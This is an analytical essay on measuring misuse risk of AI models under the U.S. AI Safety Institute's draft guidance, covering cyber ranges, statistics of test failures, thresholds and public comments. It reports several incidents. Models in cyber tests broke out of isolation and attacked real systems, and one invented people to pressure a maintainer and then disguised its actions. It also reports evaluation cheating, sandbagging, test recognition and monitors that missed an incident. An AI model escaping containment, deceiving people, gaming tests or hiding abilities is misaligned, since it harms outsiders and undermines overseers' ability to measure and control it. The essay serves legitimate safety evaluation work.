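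Models have improved quickly on such ranges. UK AISI counts Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which it tested in April 2026, among the largest jumps in cyber capability it has seen. GPT-5.5 was then the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. By July, four publicly released closed models and Kimi K3 had completed The Last Ones.

One success in ten can still be useful to an attacker if attempts are cheap. Suppose a million tokens cost $1 with Kimi K3 and $5 with a stronger model that succeeds seven times in ten, and that every attempt uses the full 100 million tokens. (The prices are invented.)

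| | Kimi K3 | Stronger model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost per attempt | $100 | $500 |
| Success rate | 10% | 70% |
| Average cost per success | $1,000 | about $710 |

The stronger model succeeds seven times as often, but each success costs only 29% less. This is why the U.S. AI Safety Institute's advice on costs matters. The calculation is rough, since one success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate from 0.3% to 45%. It also assumes that an attacker can fail nine times without consequences.

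In the test The Last Ones, nobody defends the network, the model is not penalized for setting off security alerts, and the designers built in a route to the end. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The result is not evidence that it could attack a well-defended network.

### Benchmarks that have run out of room

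CAISI now lists two older benchmarks, Cybench and CVE-Bench, as "historical" and uses them only to estimate long-term trends. Cybench consists of 40 capture-the-flag challenges. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its cyber evaluations with Cybench in February 2025. CAISI had listed it as historical within a year and a half of that date.

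Models also have limited room left to improve on CyberGym, which tests whether they can find known flaws. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on it in August 2026, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). GLM-5.3 still trailed both models on ExploitBench, so a developer that looked only at CyberGym might conclude that it had caught up.

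The Last Ones is also becoming less useful for comparing the strongest models. Ten attempts are enough to distinguish a model that succeeds seven times from one that succeeds once, but far too few to distinguish seven successes from six. Testers could run more attempts, but adding defenders and alarms would help more, because it would make the range both harder and more realistic.

Cheating by models makes the remaining differences harder to interpret. In July 2026, UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A captured flag is evidence of hacking skill only if the model got it by the intended route or by another route that would work in a real attack.

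### When tests reached real systems

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's argument for direct measurement depends on the tests being harmless. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI each disclosed that models had acted against real outside systems during cyber tests.

| Tester | How the models got out | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | They broke out of an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw | They entered the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models |
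| Anthropic | A set-up error had left the internet connection open | They gained unauthorised access to outside systems in four incidents |
| UK AISI | The testers had deliberately allowed internet access | They took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations |

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. Anthropic found three incidents, involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. Its search missed some transcripts, and in August it found a fourth incident, from January. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

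All four incidents occurred in capture-the-flag exercises that an outside company, Irregular, built for Anthropic. The instructions said Claude was in a simulation without internet access, which was false because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The instructions also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real one. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed during the hour or so it was available.

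UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, with seven models and 122 runs. In ten of the runs, models took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the exercise. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. UK AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

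Mythos 5 behaved this way in nine of 43 runs (about 21%), but this is not a reliable estimate of how often it does so, because the runs were not independent. Some agents left messages and accounts on the public internet that later agents found and used. Internet access therefore damaged the experiment as well as endangering outsiders.

The incidents also provide some evidence about real defences that the simulations did not. Claude got into the companies in Anthropic's first three incidents using basic, well-known techniques, and the two companies that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed. A range without defenders may therefore be more realistic than it sounds, at least for some targets. But defences worked elsewhere. The software repository's security systems removed the malicious package, and a careful person stopped the attempt in the British test.

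### Whether the models were simply mistaken

How testers should respond depends partly on why the models did this. In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (getting a model to behave as intended). The models had been told they were in a simulation and seemed to believe it. If that were the whole explanation, accurate instructions might be enough to prevent similar incidents.

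By September, Anthropic no longer accepted this explanation. It reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing the task. Opus 4.7 responded better to clues that nobody had authorised the attack, and attacked much less often when Anthropic added them.

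A misunderstanding may not fully explain the British incident. According to UK AISI, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone publicly challenged its code, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone. UK AISI could not yet say how far the model believed it was in a fictional test. The incident is not evidence that the agents would have ignored a clear ban on social engineering, because the testers had not given them one.

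Newer models do not reliably behave more safely. In Anthropic's simulation of its incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Those two models acted harmfully only after correctly describing the environment as simulated, so they might behave differently on a real network. UK AISI found in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

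### What isolation requires

The U.S. AI Safety Institute says that direct measurement can be done in "isolated, simulated, or otherwise non-harmful contexts", but its advice on running cyber tests in Appendix E includes nothing on how to keep a model inside one. The appendix mentions an agent's internet access as a source of contamination, since the agent could look up solutions, and lists a web browser among the tools that may improve performance. This omission mattered less in January 2025, when models were much weaker. UK AISI says it considered the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. NIST has since published separate practices on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation.

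Anthropic's incidents happened because everyone involved thought the test environment was sealed off from the internet, and nobody had checked properly. Before a test starts, testers should try to reach the internet from every machine the model can use. Anthropic says this check, together with live monitoring, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Testers should also avoid fictional targets that share a name with a real organisation.

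Software that blocks internet access fails if the model can break through it, as OpenAI's models did. Testers therefore have to judge whether the barrier will hold against the model under test, whose abilities they may not know yet. For the most capable models, running the range on machines with no physical route to the internet would be safer, although this is harder when the model runs on a company's cloud servers.

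Complete isolation makes tests less realistic. UK AISI allowed internet access because real attackers have it and because the agents needed to download tools. Appendix E instead suggests using transcripts to find out which tools a model tries to use and installing them in advance. Testers can also put copies of useful websites inside the range. These measures won't reproduce everything a real attacker can find online, so the score may be somewhat too low. UK AISI now requires testers to justify internet access case by case, and is building controls to limit what its ranges can reach.

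Watching a test while it runs could limit the damage if isolation fails. UK AISI's agents began acting outside the exercise on 25 July, but its security team did not notice until 28 July, when general monitoring picked up unusual traffic. The team then stopped all the runs within about an hour. Anthropic's runs each lasted 10 to 34 hours, which would also have left time to intervene.

The monitor should be able to block actions and not rely on the model's description of its actions. When Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the incidents, those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Another type, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

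Testers also need to check that an exercise can be solved. In several of the British runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the exercise. UK AISI thinks such tasks may push models towards more drastic methods, though some agents went beyond the exercise even with correct instructions. An unsolvable task also measures capability poorly, because a model that respects the limits will fail it however skilled it is.

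The safeguards that normally protect the public cannot fill these gaps during a capability test. Anthropic and UK AISI had switched off the filters that block cyberattacks so that refusals would not lower the scores. Anthropic found that the filters on its released Fable 5 model would have blocked its three main incidents. Without these filters, testers have to rely on isolation while they encourage the model to attack.

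## How much can an evaluation result prove?

Suppose Heron tries 60 times to break into a well-isolated practice network and fails every time. In the second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute gives several reasons why a developer should be cautious about concluding from such a result that criminals could not use a model for similar attacks. Some of these reasons apply even to a perfectly run test.

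One limitation is that a model is only part of what an attacker needs. Existing controls on dangerous materials may matter more than anything a model can do. For example, suppose that only one attacker in 100 can get a certain material, and that a model raises the share who can do the technical work from 20% to 40%. If the two are independent, the share who can do both doubles from 0.2% to 0.4%, but a test of the technical work alone would put that share at 40%.

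Results may also fail to carry over to the real world. A model's performance on one task can be poor evidence of its performance on another that looks similar. People can build a general-purpose model into systems its developer never considered, so the developer may not have tested the use that turns out to matter. Attackers may have time, equipment or rare skills that the testers lack.

The evaluation methods are immature, and the institute asks developers to keep this in mind when they interpret results. It acknowledges in a footnote that current science may not allow developers to meet all of its objectives fully, in which case its practices may mainly help them get closer.

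### Errors in both directions

Tests that take few resources to run can raise false alarms, and testers can miss real abilities when their elicitation is weak. For example, Heron first scored 10% on the break-in exercises, but better elicitation raised its score to 52%.

In chemistry and biology, where a missed ability could cost many lives, the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests taking steps to avoid such misses and leaning towards caution when results conflict. This has a price. Suppose a developer runs five tests for the same dangerous ability. Each test misses the ability 30% of the time when a model has it, and raises a false alarm 10% of the time when a model does not. If the errors are independent, the result depends heavily on how the developer combines the tests:

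| The developer treats Heron as dangerous if it passes | Chance of missing a real ability | Chance of a false alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A single test | 30% | 10% |
| Any of the five tests | 0.2% | 41% |
| At least three of the five | 16% | 0.9% |

Acting on any worrying result almost eliminates missed abilities, but it also flags a harmless model two times in five. Such a false alarm is acceptable if it only leads to a more realistic test, but it is a serious loss if it cancels a release. It is also optimistic to assume that the tests are independent. If all five use the same poor prompts, they will tend to miss the same abilities, so running five will be little better than running one.

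### What 60 failures can rule out

If Heron's chance of success on each attempt is *p*, the chance that 60 independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. To find the highest success rate that still fits the result reasonably well, the developer sets this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.05

After 60 failures in 60 attempts, the developer can say with 95% confidence that Heron succeeds on no more than about 5% of attempts. The true rate may well be zero, but 60 attempts are too few to rule out a rate close to 5%.

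An attacker may be able to try many times. At a success rate of 5%, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

More testing lowers this figure slowly:

| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate per attempt (95% confidence) | Chance of at least one success in 20 attempts at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 5% | 64% |
| 300 | 1% | 18% |
| 1,170 | 0.26% | 5% |

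These figures are based on the assumptions that every attempt has the same chance of success, the practice network is as hard to attack as a real one, the attacker uses Heron exactly as well as the testers did, and nothing stops the attacker after a failure. If a hospital's security team shut the attacker out after three attempts, the 64% would fall to about 14%. An attacker who learned from each failure would do better than the formula predicts.

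Independence is probably the weakest assumption. The testers may have given Heron the same instructions and tools every time, and a mistake in them could make all 60 attempts fail together. Suppose that, before the test, the developer saw a 20% chance that Heron could carry out the attack fairly often, and a 10% chance that a fault in the test would hide this. In a sound test, a model with that ability would almost certainly succeed at least once in 60 attempts. After 60 failures, the chance that Heron has the ability is therefore about

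(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%

That is much lower than 20%, but the figure would still be 2.4% if the developer ran 6,000 attempts instead of 60. To lower the figure further, the developer has to check the test itself, for instance by having a human expert complete it with the same tools.

### Allowing for later improvements

Even a faultless test measures only what Heron can do when it is tested. The institute wants developers to estimate how much users will improve on that after release. In the cyber appendix, however, it admits that evaluators cannot realistically recreate all of that experimentation in a limited time, and that the field still needs better ways to estimate its effect.

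Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques for improving a finished model. The institute cites their review in both drafts. To compare gains on different tests, they asked how much more computing the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

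Here C is the computing used to train the model, and C′ is the amount needed to match the improved model's performance without the technique. For example, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that had learned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine beat the much larger GPT-3 on some tests of facts and mathematics. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing to train, so the gain on those tests was more than 20.

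| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as a share of training | Cost of running the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training it to use a web browser | More than 13 (answering questions) | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Asking it to reason step by step | More than 9 (many tests) | None | 10 times higher |
| Running it as an agent that can learn from its mistakes | More than 10 (programming) | None | About 80 times higher |
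| Generating 100 answers and choosing the best with a trained checker | More than 26 (mathematics) | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |

Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed improved a model more than training it with five times as much computing would, and some improved it more than training with twenty times as much. Many were also cheap. The computing used to train GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, so a technique that cost 0.01% as much would cost $5,000, which a criminal gang could afford.

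Davidson and colleagues calculated these rough figures from other researchers' results and do not have high confidence in any single one. The gains often apply only to particular kinds of task. Step-by-step reasoning and tool use are now standard, so a competent test in 2026 already includes them, and attackers get no further gain from them.

METR (2024) found some reason to expect smaller gains from outsiders. It tested agents built on several versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on a mixed set of fairly easy tasks. OpenAI's improvements after the initial training raised the agents' success rate by 26 percentage points, about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. METR then added better prompts and tools, which produced a smaller further gain that was not statistically significant. In its guide to evaluations, METR cautions that the tasks may have suited the best GPT-4 agents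 so closely that the results overstate the effect of such improvements.

If the pattern holds, a developer should worry at least as much about its own updates as about outsiders' techniques, and should retest Heron after each major update. But these models are several generations old, so their results are weak evidence of how much attackers could still improve a 2026 model.

A developer can turn an estimated gain into points on a test. Suppose its earlier models scored ten points higher on the break-in exercises for each tenfold increase in training computing. A fivefold gain would then add about seven points and a twentyfold gain about 13, so Heron's 52% could become 59% or 65%. If the developer considers 60% dangerous, the higher estimate is a reason to add stronger safeguards now. Davidson and colleagues suggest this kind of "safety buffer", in which protective measures begin before a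 model reaches the level of ability that seems hazardous.

### Residual risk and the margin of safety

Before release, the developer has to combine what it knows about Heron's abilities, its safeguards and the planned deployment into an estimate of residual risk. The U.S. AI Safety Institute gives no formula for this, but developers could adapt the adjustment for safeguards from the ransomware model:

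residual risk = risk without safeguards × share of misuse that gets past them

Suppose that Heron without safeguards would add $100 million a year to hospitals' losses. If the safeguards stop 95% of misuse, the residual risk is $5 million a year. If they stop only 90%, it is $10 million. That difference of five percentage points doubles the residual risk, and few red-team exercises are precise enough to rule out an error of that size. If the developer publishes the weights and attackers remove the safeguards, the residual risk could approach the full $100 million.

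Suppose a developer estimates the residual risk at $10 million and will tolerate $25 million, while the actual risk, which nobody knows, is $18 million. The institute suggests a margin of safety to allow for such errors, but it changed how it defined that margin between drafts.

| | The margin lies between | Size in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First draft | Estimated risk and the developer's tolerance | $15 million |
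| Second draft | Estimated risk and actual risk | $8 million |

The developer can calculate the $15 million and delay the release if that seems too small, but it can't calculate the $8 million without knowing the actual risk. It can only guess how far off its estimate might be and add that amount.

The newer definition does make clearer that the margin covers uncertainty in the tests and the risk estimates. But an allowance for error affects the decision only if the developer compares the total with some limit:

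estimated risk + allowance for error ≤ tolerance

Neither draft specifies how large the margin should be. A developer that doubled its $10 million estimate would still be within its $25 million tolerance, but tripling the estimate would exceed it.

### What a result can decide without a threshold

In the first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute asked developers to set a risk threshold for each threat profile. They were to consider how much the model might cut the cost of a crime, raise the number of people who could commit it, or increase the scale or quality of the attack, and weigh these dangers against the model's benefits. If the risk of model theft exceeded the thresholds, developers were to adjust or halt the model's development.

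The second draft still has advice on halting development when the danger of unauthorised access is too high, and refers to developers' "risk tolerances". But it removes the thresholds for each profile, which NIST did not list among the main changes.

Measurements can answer some questions without a threshold for acceptable risk. If one filter leaves a residual risk of $10 million and another leaves $15 million, and they are otherwise equally good, the developer should choose the first. Tests can also show whether an update has made Heron more dangerous, or which threat profile needs the most work, but they can't establish that a residual risk of $10 million is acceptable.

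A developer also needs a threshold to design a good test. Sixty attempts are enough if only success rates above 5% would be worrying, but far too few if a 1% rate would be. Similarly, a developer has to decide what size of effect would be worrying before planning an uplift study to rule it out.

There is a reasonable case for letting developers set thresholds, since they know the most about a model's benefits and planned release. The same test score may matter much more in a model that anyone can download than in one released only to a few vetted hospitals. Risk estimates can also be so rough, as in the ransomware model, that almost any limit a developer chose would fall within the estimated range.

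In a related comment on the first draft, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) asked the institute to recognise the current limits of misuse measurement and to label practices "aspirational" where it could not offer technical guidance. Setting a numerical limit on a risk that nobody can measure well would probably be one of those practices.

However, these arguments mostly support letting developers choose their own thresholds, which the first draft already allowed. They give less support to letting developers choose after seeing the results. A developer who waits has a strong incentive to pick a threshold that Heron meets, because the developer earns the revenue from a release while most of the harm falls on other people.

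Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) took a firmer position in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, which appeared in the same month as the second draft. They adapted NIST's general AI Risk Management Framework for developers of large models and treat setting risk-tolerance thresholds as a minimum expectation. They also quote the framework's advice that development and deployment should "cease in a safe manner" when a system presents unacceptable risks. A developer can follow that advice consistently only if it has decided which risks are unacceptable.

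Developers can avoid much of the false precision by basing the limit on something they can observe. Heron's developer could decide before testing to delay the release if the red team gets working attack code through an ordinary customer account. This limit requires no dollar estimate, and outsiders with access to the results could check whether the developer kept its word. The institute could have recommended limits like this instead of dropping the request.

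### Models that recognise tests or hold back

The calculations so far rely on the model performing as well as it can in every test. A model might instead detect that it is being tested and behave differently, or deliberately score below its real ability, which researchers call *sandbagging*. The second draft discusses neither problem, even though its definition of a dual-use foundation model covers models that could make it possible to evade human control through deception. Barrett and colleagues expanded their coverage of both in January 2025, including sandbagging in tests of hazardous capabilities.

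The guidance may omit sandbagging because it focuses on malicious people. MIRI acknowledged that focus in its comments on the first draft but saw a need for future guidance on misalignment, which includes models pursuing goals their developers did not intend. But sandbagging matters for misuse too, because a criminal might later draw out an ability the model hid from its developer.

Evaluation results can be harder to interpret when a model recognises that it is being tested. In Anthropic's 2026 simulations of its cyber incident, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully only when they had recognised the simulation, so the test may have overstated the danger. It would be more dangerous for a test to understate it. If Heron refuses a request because it suspects a test, but would help a real criminal, its developer will overrate the safeguards.

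Recognising a test does not in itself lower a model's capability score, but deliberately underperforming (sandbagging) does, and it is harder to notice than a refusal. When models refused a task in ABC-Bench, the biology benchmark, the test had obviously not measured their ability. A sandbagging model could instead give plausible wrong answers, and its score would look like any other low score. Researchers have instructed or trained models to fail questions on dangerous subjects while answering others normally. These experiments show that models can sandbag, but not how often they do it unprompted.

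Sandbagging weakens a negative result in the same way as the hidden fault in the 60-attempt example. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 30% chance that Heron would hide the ability if it had it. Sixty failures then lower the chance that Heron has the ability from 20% to about 7%, and further failures barely lower it. This matters most for cheap screening tests, because they are used to clear models that fail them. A success is still good evidence of ability, as long as the model did not cheat.

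To reduce the doubt, developers can train a copy of Heron on correct solutions to similar tasks, which may bring out an ability it doesn't show when merely asked. The institute already recommends further training as a form of elicitation, so this would need little new advice. Developers can also look for odd patterns, such as Heron scoring below a weaker predecessor, or writing excellent software but missing simple security flaws.

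Making tests look more like ordinary use should help as well, and testers can search transcripts for signs that the model has detected a test. A transcript with no such signs is only weak evidence that the model didn't detect the test, since it may do so without mentioning it. After release, the developer can check whether users get Heron to do things it failed to do in testing. If they do, the developer of a hosted model can still restrict access.

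## Can developers carry out these measurements?

To measure misuse risk, a developer has to pay for tests, find people able to run them and learn something about likely attackers. Many of the organisations that commented on the guidance doubted that developers could do all this. Others complained that the U.S. AI Safety Institute had asked for too little or explained too little. Most of the organisations commented on the first draft in 2024, and the institute answered some of their complaints in the second draft.

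### Methods that do not exist yet

SIIA's *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024) states the main objection most plainly. SIIA, a trade association of nearly 400 companies, noted that NIST opened its first draft by acknowledging that the measurement of misuse risk was immature. NIST then recommended practices that depend on such measurement, although no formal standards existed for them. SIIA wanted NIST to provide technical guidance for every practice, and to call a practice "aspirational" if it had none to offer. Abbate and Lekas, who signed the letter, explained in an article that this label would separate practices that depend on future research from those that developers can use today.

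A label matters even in a voluntary document because lawmakers borrow from NIST. SIIA gave Colorado's AI law as an example. If a state made the guidance mandatory, a company could break the law by not making a measurement that nobody knows how to make.

The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies, universities and non-profits that promotes open AI development, raised the same problem with the first draft. It asked NIST to recommend research into the missing methods instead of assuming that developers could already apply them. CDT and Data & Society, which wanted stronger guidance in most other respects, agreed that NIST had written its objectives as if the uncertainties were easy to resolve.

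In a footnote to the second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledges that some objectives may not be fully achievable given the state of the science. It also added the appendices on methods. The AI Alliance later said that NIST had adopted many of the Alliance's recommendations, but the institute kept the measurement practices and did not label any of them aspirational. The footnote would be more useful if it distinguished between practices. Automated benchmarks are routine, while estimating the yearly probability of a biological attack is close to guesswork, and a newcomer cannot tell this from the list of practices.

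Immature methods are also a poor reason not to measure at all, since the developer would then release its model knowing even less. A more useful response is to base decisions on whatever developers can measure best. Schuett and colleagues, commenting on the first draft from GovAI, proposed doing this with two kinds of threshold:

- A *risk threshold* is a limit on the probability and severity of harm, such as $25 million a year in expected losses.
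- A *capability threshold* is a level of ability that calls for particular safeguards. For example, if more than 10% of novices can break into a practice hospital network with Heron's help, the developer must have a filter that a red team has failed to bypass.

They argued that risk estimates are too unreliable to base release decisions on. They said a developer should mainly use its risk threshold to set its capability threshold, then compare test results with the capability threshold.

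Choosing 10% as the right figure still requires an unreliable estimate. If that estimate is wrong, every release decision that relies on it may be wrong too. But experts can spend months on it and publish their reasons, whereas a developer that estimates the risk afresh for each model may have only a few weeks before launch.

### Too little information about attackers

Misuse risk depends on how many people will try to cause harm, which a developer cannot find out by testing its model. The AI Alliance complained that the first draft asked developers to measure threat profiles without explaining how to develop or prioritise them. The U.S. AI Safety Institute says in the second draft's cyber appendix that organisations often can't predict how each attacker might misuse a model, because attackers are so numerous and varied.

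Suppose a laboratory study finds that Heron raises novices' success rate at a dangerous task from 2% to 6%. The number of additional successful attacks each year is then

number of attempts × (0.06 − 0.02)

If three people a year make an attempt, Heron adds 0.12 successes a year, or about one every eight years. If 300 people do, it adds 12 a year. The developer may have measured the four percentage points well, but its estimate of the risk can still be wrong by a factor of 100 if it doesn't know how many people will make an attempt.

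The institute recommends that developers work with government agencies, which know more about attackers. Specialists from two government departments helped test OpenAI's o1, but a small company has no obvious way to ask for the same help. CAISI still tests models, and its 2026 reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are public. Those reports help developers compare capabilities, but they don't show who is planning an attack.

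A developer without government contacts still has some information to use. The institute points to past incidents and to the Homeland Security Planning Scenarios, a set of emergency scenarios that the US government wrote for its own planning. The FBI publishes annual figures on cybercrime complaints and losses. A company that hosts its own model can also study the misuse it detects. Under Practice 7.2, developers share threat profiles with one another to build common knowledge and "save resources", so that they don't each have to commission the same research on, for example, ransomware gangs.

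These sources help much more with cybercrime than with biological weapons, for which the number of attempts is small and partly secret. For biological weapons, a developer could report a conditional result, such as that Heron adds four successes for every 100 attempts. An agency with better information could then supply the number of attempts. Its count of existing plots would not be enough, since some people would try only because Heron made the task look manageable.

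Developers can also give information to the government. Schuett and colleagues suggested that developers report some findings directly to officials before release, so that officials could prepare, for instance by putting more resources into cybersecurity. Developers don't need to know anything about attackers to do this, but officials must be able to act on the warning before the model comes out.

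### Cost and scarce expertise

The most informative tests take a great deal of people's time. The studies and exercises described in earlier sections give an idea of the scale:

| Exercise | People | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RAND's planning study (main comparison) | 12 teams of three | Seven weeks |
| Los Alamos laboratory pilot | 10 novices | A task of about three days, with up to two attempts |
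| Active Site's laboratory trial | 153 novices | Up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks |
| Anthropic's first outside test of its filters | 183 participants | At least 3,000 hours in total, over about two months |
| Expert estimates for SaferAI's ransomware model | 9 experts | Weeks or months |

If everyone in the Active Site trial had attended every session, they would have spent 153 × 39 × 4 ≈ 23,900 hours in the laboratory. At a hypothetical wage of $25 an hour, their time would cost almost $600,000, not including staff, equipment or materials.

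Such costs fall hardest on small developers, because a study costs about the same whoever commissions it. A $2 million study would be 0.2% of a $1 billion development budget but 40% of a $5 million one. Even developers who can afford a study can't always get the expertise it requires. The institute says that information about chemical and biological weapons may be "closely guarded". Few people know both the science and security, and large companies and governments compete to hire them.

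The Institute for Security and Technology's *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025), on the second draft, is more optimistic about the costs. It argues that good risk management pays for itself through government contracts, investment, recruitment and fewer lawsuits. As evidence, it cites a report by the consultancy Bain that organisations with an effective approach to responsible AI doubled the profit impact of their AI work. But well-run companies may simply be better at both responsible AI and profiting from AI, and the figure doesn't show whether an eight-week laboratory trial would pay for itself.

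#### Less work for less dangerous models

The institute's first response to the problem of cost is to make effort proportionate. It says in the second draft that implementation may vary with a developer's "size and resources", and elsewhere that it should be proportionate to the model's risks. These principles can conflict, because a company of 30 people can release a model that helps with cyberattacks as much as one from a company of 3,000.

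Schuett and colleagues estimated in 2024 that developers had publicly released at least 180 models large enough to meet the size requirement in the official definition of a dual-use foundation model, although few if any seemed to them to pose serious risks. They suggested scaling the effort to the model, with the most extensive practices for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and fewer, less detailed threat profiles for smaller models.

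A common rule of thumb shows what this would mean. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter and each token of training text, so a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about a sixteenth of the proposed threshold, so its developer could use the lighter version.

Developers can easily apply the rule before training starts. But Schuett and colleagues called computing a good but imperfect proxy for capability. The proxy gets worse as developers learn to get more capability from the same amount of computing, for instance through the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed. A developer could use the threshold for planning and then run a few inexpensive capability tests to check whether the lighter treatment is justified for its model.

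#### Relying on someone else's study

The second reply is to compare the model with a proxy model. This works only if somebody has already paid for a good and sufficiently recent study of the proxy.

The second condition is becoming a problem. The Active Site trial gives some reassurance about models from mid-2025. A developer can rely on it for a model that is clearly weaker than those, but not for a stronger one. The British government's testers estimate that recent open models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber tests. If the gap in biology is similar, an open model released at the end of 2026 is probably already stronger than the models in the trial.

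Small developers therefore depend on a steady supply of new studies that they can't afford themselves. Each company has an incentive to wait for another to pay. Industry bodies and governments could solve this by sharing the cost. If ten developers jointly commissioned the $2 million study, each would pay $200,000. Titus and Langevin similarly suggested in response to the first draft that companies develop benchmarks together, because realistic ones are hard to build and keep up to date.

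### Models that anyone can download

Several groups also complained about how the first draft treated open models. The AI Alliance objected to recommendations that developers monitor a model's use or withdraw access, which they can't do once other people have copies. SIIA thought the institute's advice on release decisions would be extremely difficult for any developer to follow, and perhaps impossible for developers of open models. TechFreedom (2024), a technology policy group, said the institute had told developers of open models to add safeguards without asking whether closed models or other technologies posed comparable risks. In its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Center for Data Innovation asked for guidance tailored to each kind of model.

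NIST says it revised the second draft to stress marginal risk and to support "proportional application" by open developers. For a highly capable open model, proportional application should often mean more testing before release, even though the term suggests lighter duties. Schuett and colleagues likewise wanted extensive assessments before release because it is irreversible, though they also listed benefits of open models, including outside research and less concentrated control. They advised against openly releasing a model more capable than all existing ones.

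Openly releasing a model's weights makes misuse risk harder to measure in some ways and easier in others. The developer can no longer count misuse, and it has to test its safeguards against people who can retrain the model. However, outsiders can test the model without asking permission, so the developer may get a thorough evaluation from a government or university for free, but only after it is too late to withhold the model.

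A staged release partly avoids this problem. In Appendix B, the institute suggests offering a model through an API before publishing its weights. Heron's developer could spend three months, for example, watching how customers use the model and letting outside researchers test it, and could still decide to keep the weights private. The developer would have to pay for hosting, which some small developers and universities may be unable to do, but a cloud provider could host the model for them.

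### People and circumstances

Other critics accepted that developers can test models but doubted that they can learn enough about harm from the tests. CDT and Data & Society argued that misuse depends on who has access to a model, what they want, what they already know, and how well society can defend itself. They wanted developers to consult social scientists, public health experts and people likely to be targets of misuse.

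Heron's developer might measure perfectly how much the model helps with ransomware and still misjudge the danger. A gang may avoid Heron because the company keeps records of conversations, and use a slightly worse model on its own computers. Or it may already know one reliable way into hospital networks and see no reason to learn another. Benchmarks can't reveal these choices, but criminologists could learn about them by interviewing offenders.

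Parts of the second draft cover human behavior. Under Practice 1.3, developers consider attackers' motives and numbers, and uplift studies involve observing how people use a model. In comments it submitted alone, CDT called the second draft a "marked improvement". It still wanted the institute to say explicitly that relevant experts include social scientists, who could study how attackers are likely to behave or how abusers usually make and spread sexual imagery. Involving social scientists would be inexpensive for most developers, since a few weeks of a criminologist's time costs far less than a laboratory trial.

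A related objection concerns the products that other companies build. The AI Alliance pointed out that summarising a restaurant's lunch menu and summarising terrorist threats are the same technical task with very different risks. CDT and Data & Society gave two reasons why a test of the original model may not predict the risk of a finished product:

- The test may measure something irrelevant to the product. A tendency to tell users what they want to hear might be a reasonable sign that a model can manipulate people, but it hardly matters in an app that sets reminders.
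- Other companies may weaken the safeguards without meaning to. Further training can do this even when the training data look harmless.

SIIA concluded that the institute should spread responsibility along the whole supply chain, because measuring misuse depends heavily on who uses a model and how. That is reasonable for risks that arise in a particular product. But if every company waits for the next one to test, the testing may never happen, and a small app maker is even less able than Heron's developer to run a biology trial. The original developer should still measure dangerous abilities that would carry over into many products.

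A model's developer can also make testing easier for others. CDT and Data & Society praised Meta and Google for publishing safety guides and tools with their open models. Meta's included data for evaluating security and content safety. An app maker could rerun such tests at little cost after modifying the model, to check whether its safeguards still work.

### Advice that was too vague

Industry groups thought the institute had asked for too much, while several research groups thought its guidance needed more explanation. The complaints overlapped, since both SIIA, an industry group, and the researchers Schuett and colleagues wanted more instructions on how to measure.

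Schuett and colleagues noted that the first draft did not explain whether to estimate risk in numbers or words, who should make the estimates, or how to combine them. The second draft partly addresses this. Practice 1.3 now suggests using both numbers and words where possible, Appendix D suggests structured methods for consulting experts, and Appendix E includes formulas. The draft still gives no general method for combining several experts' estimates.

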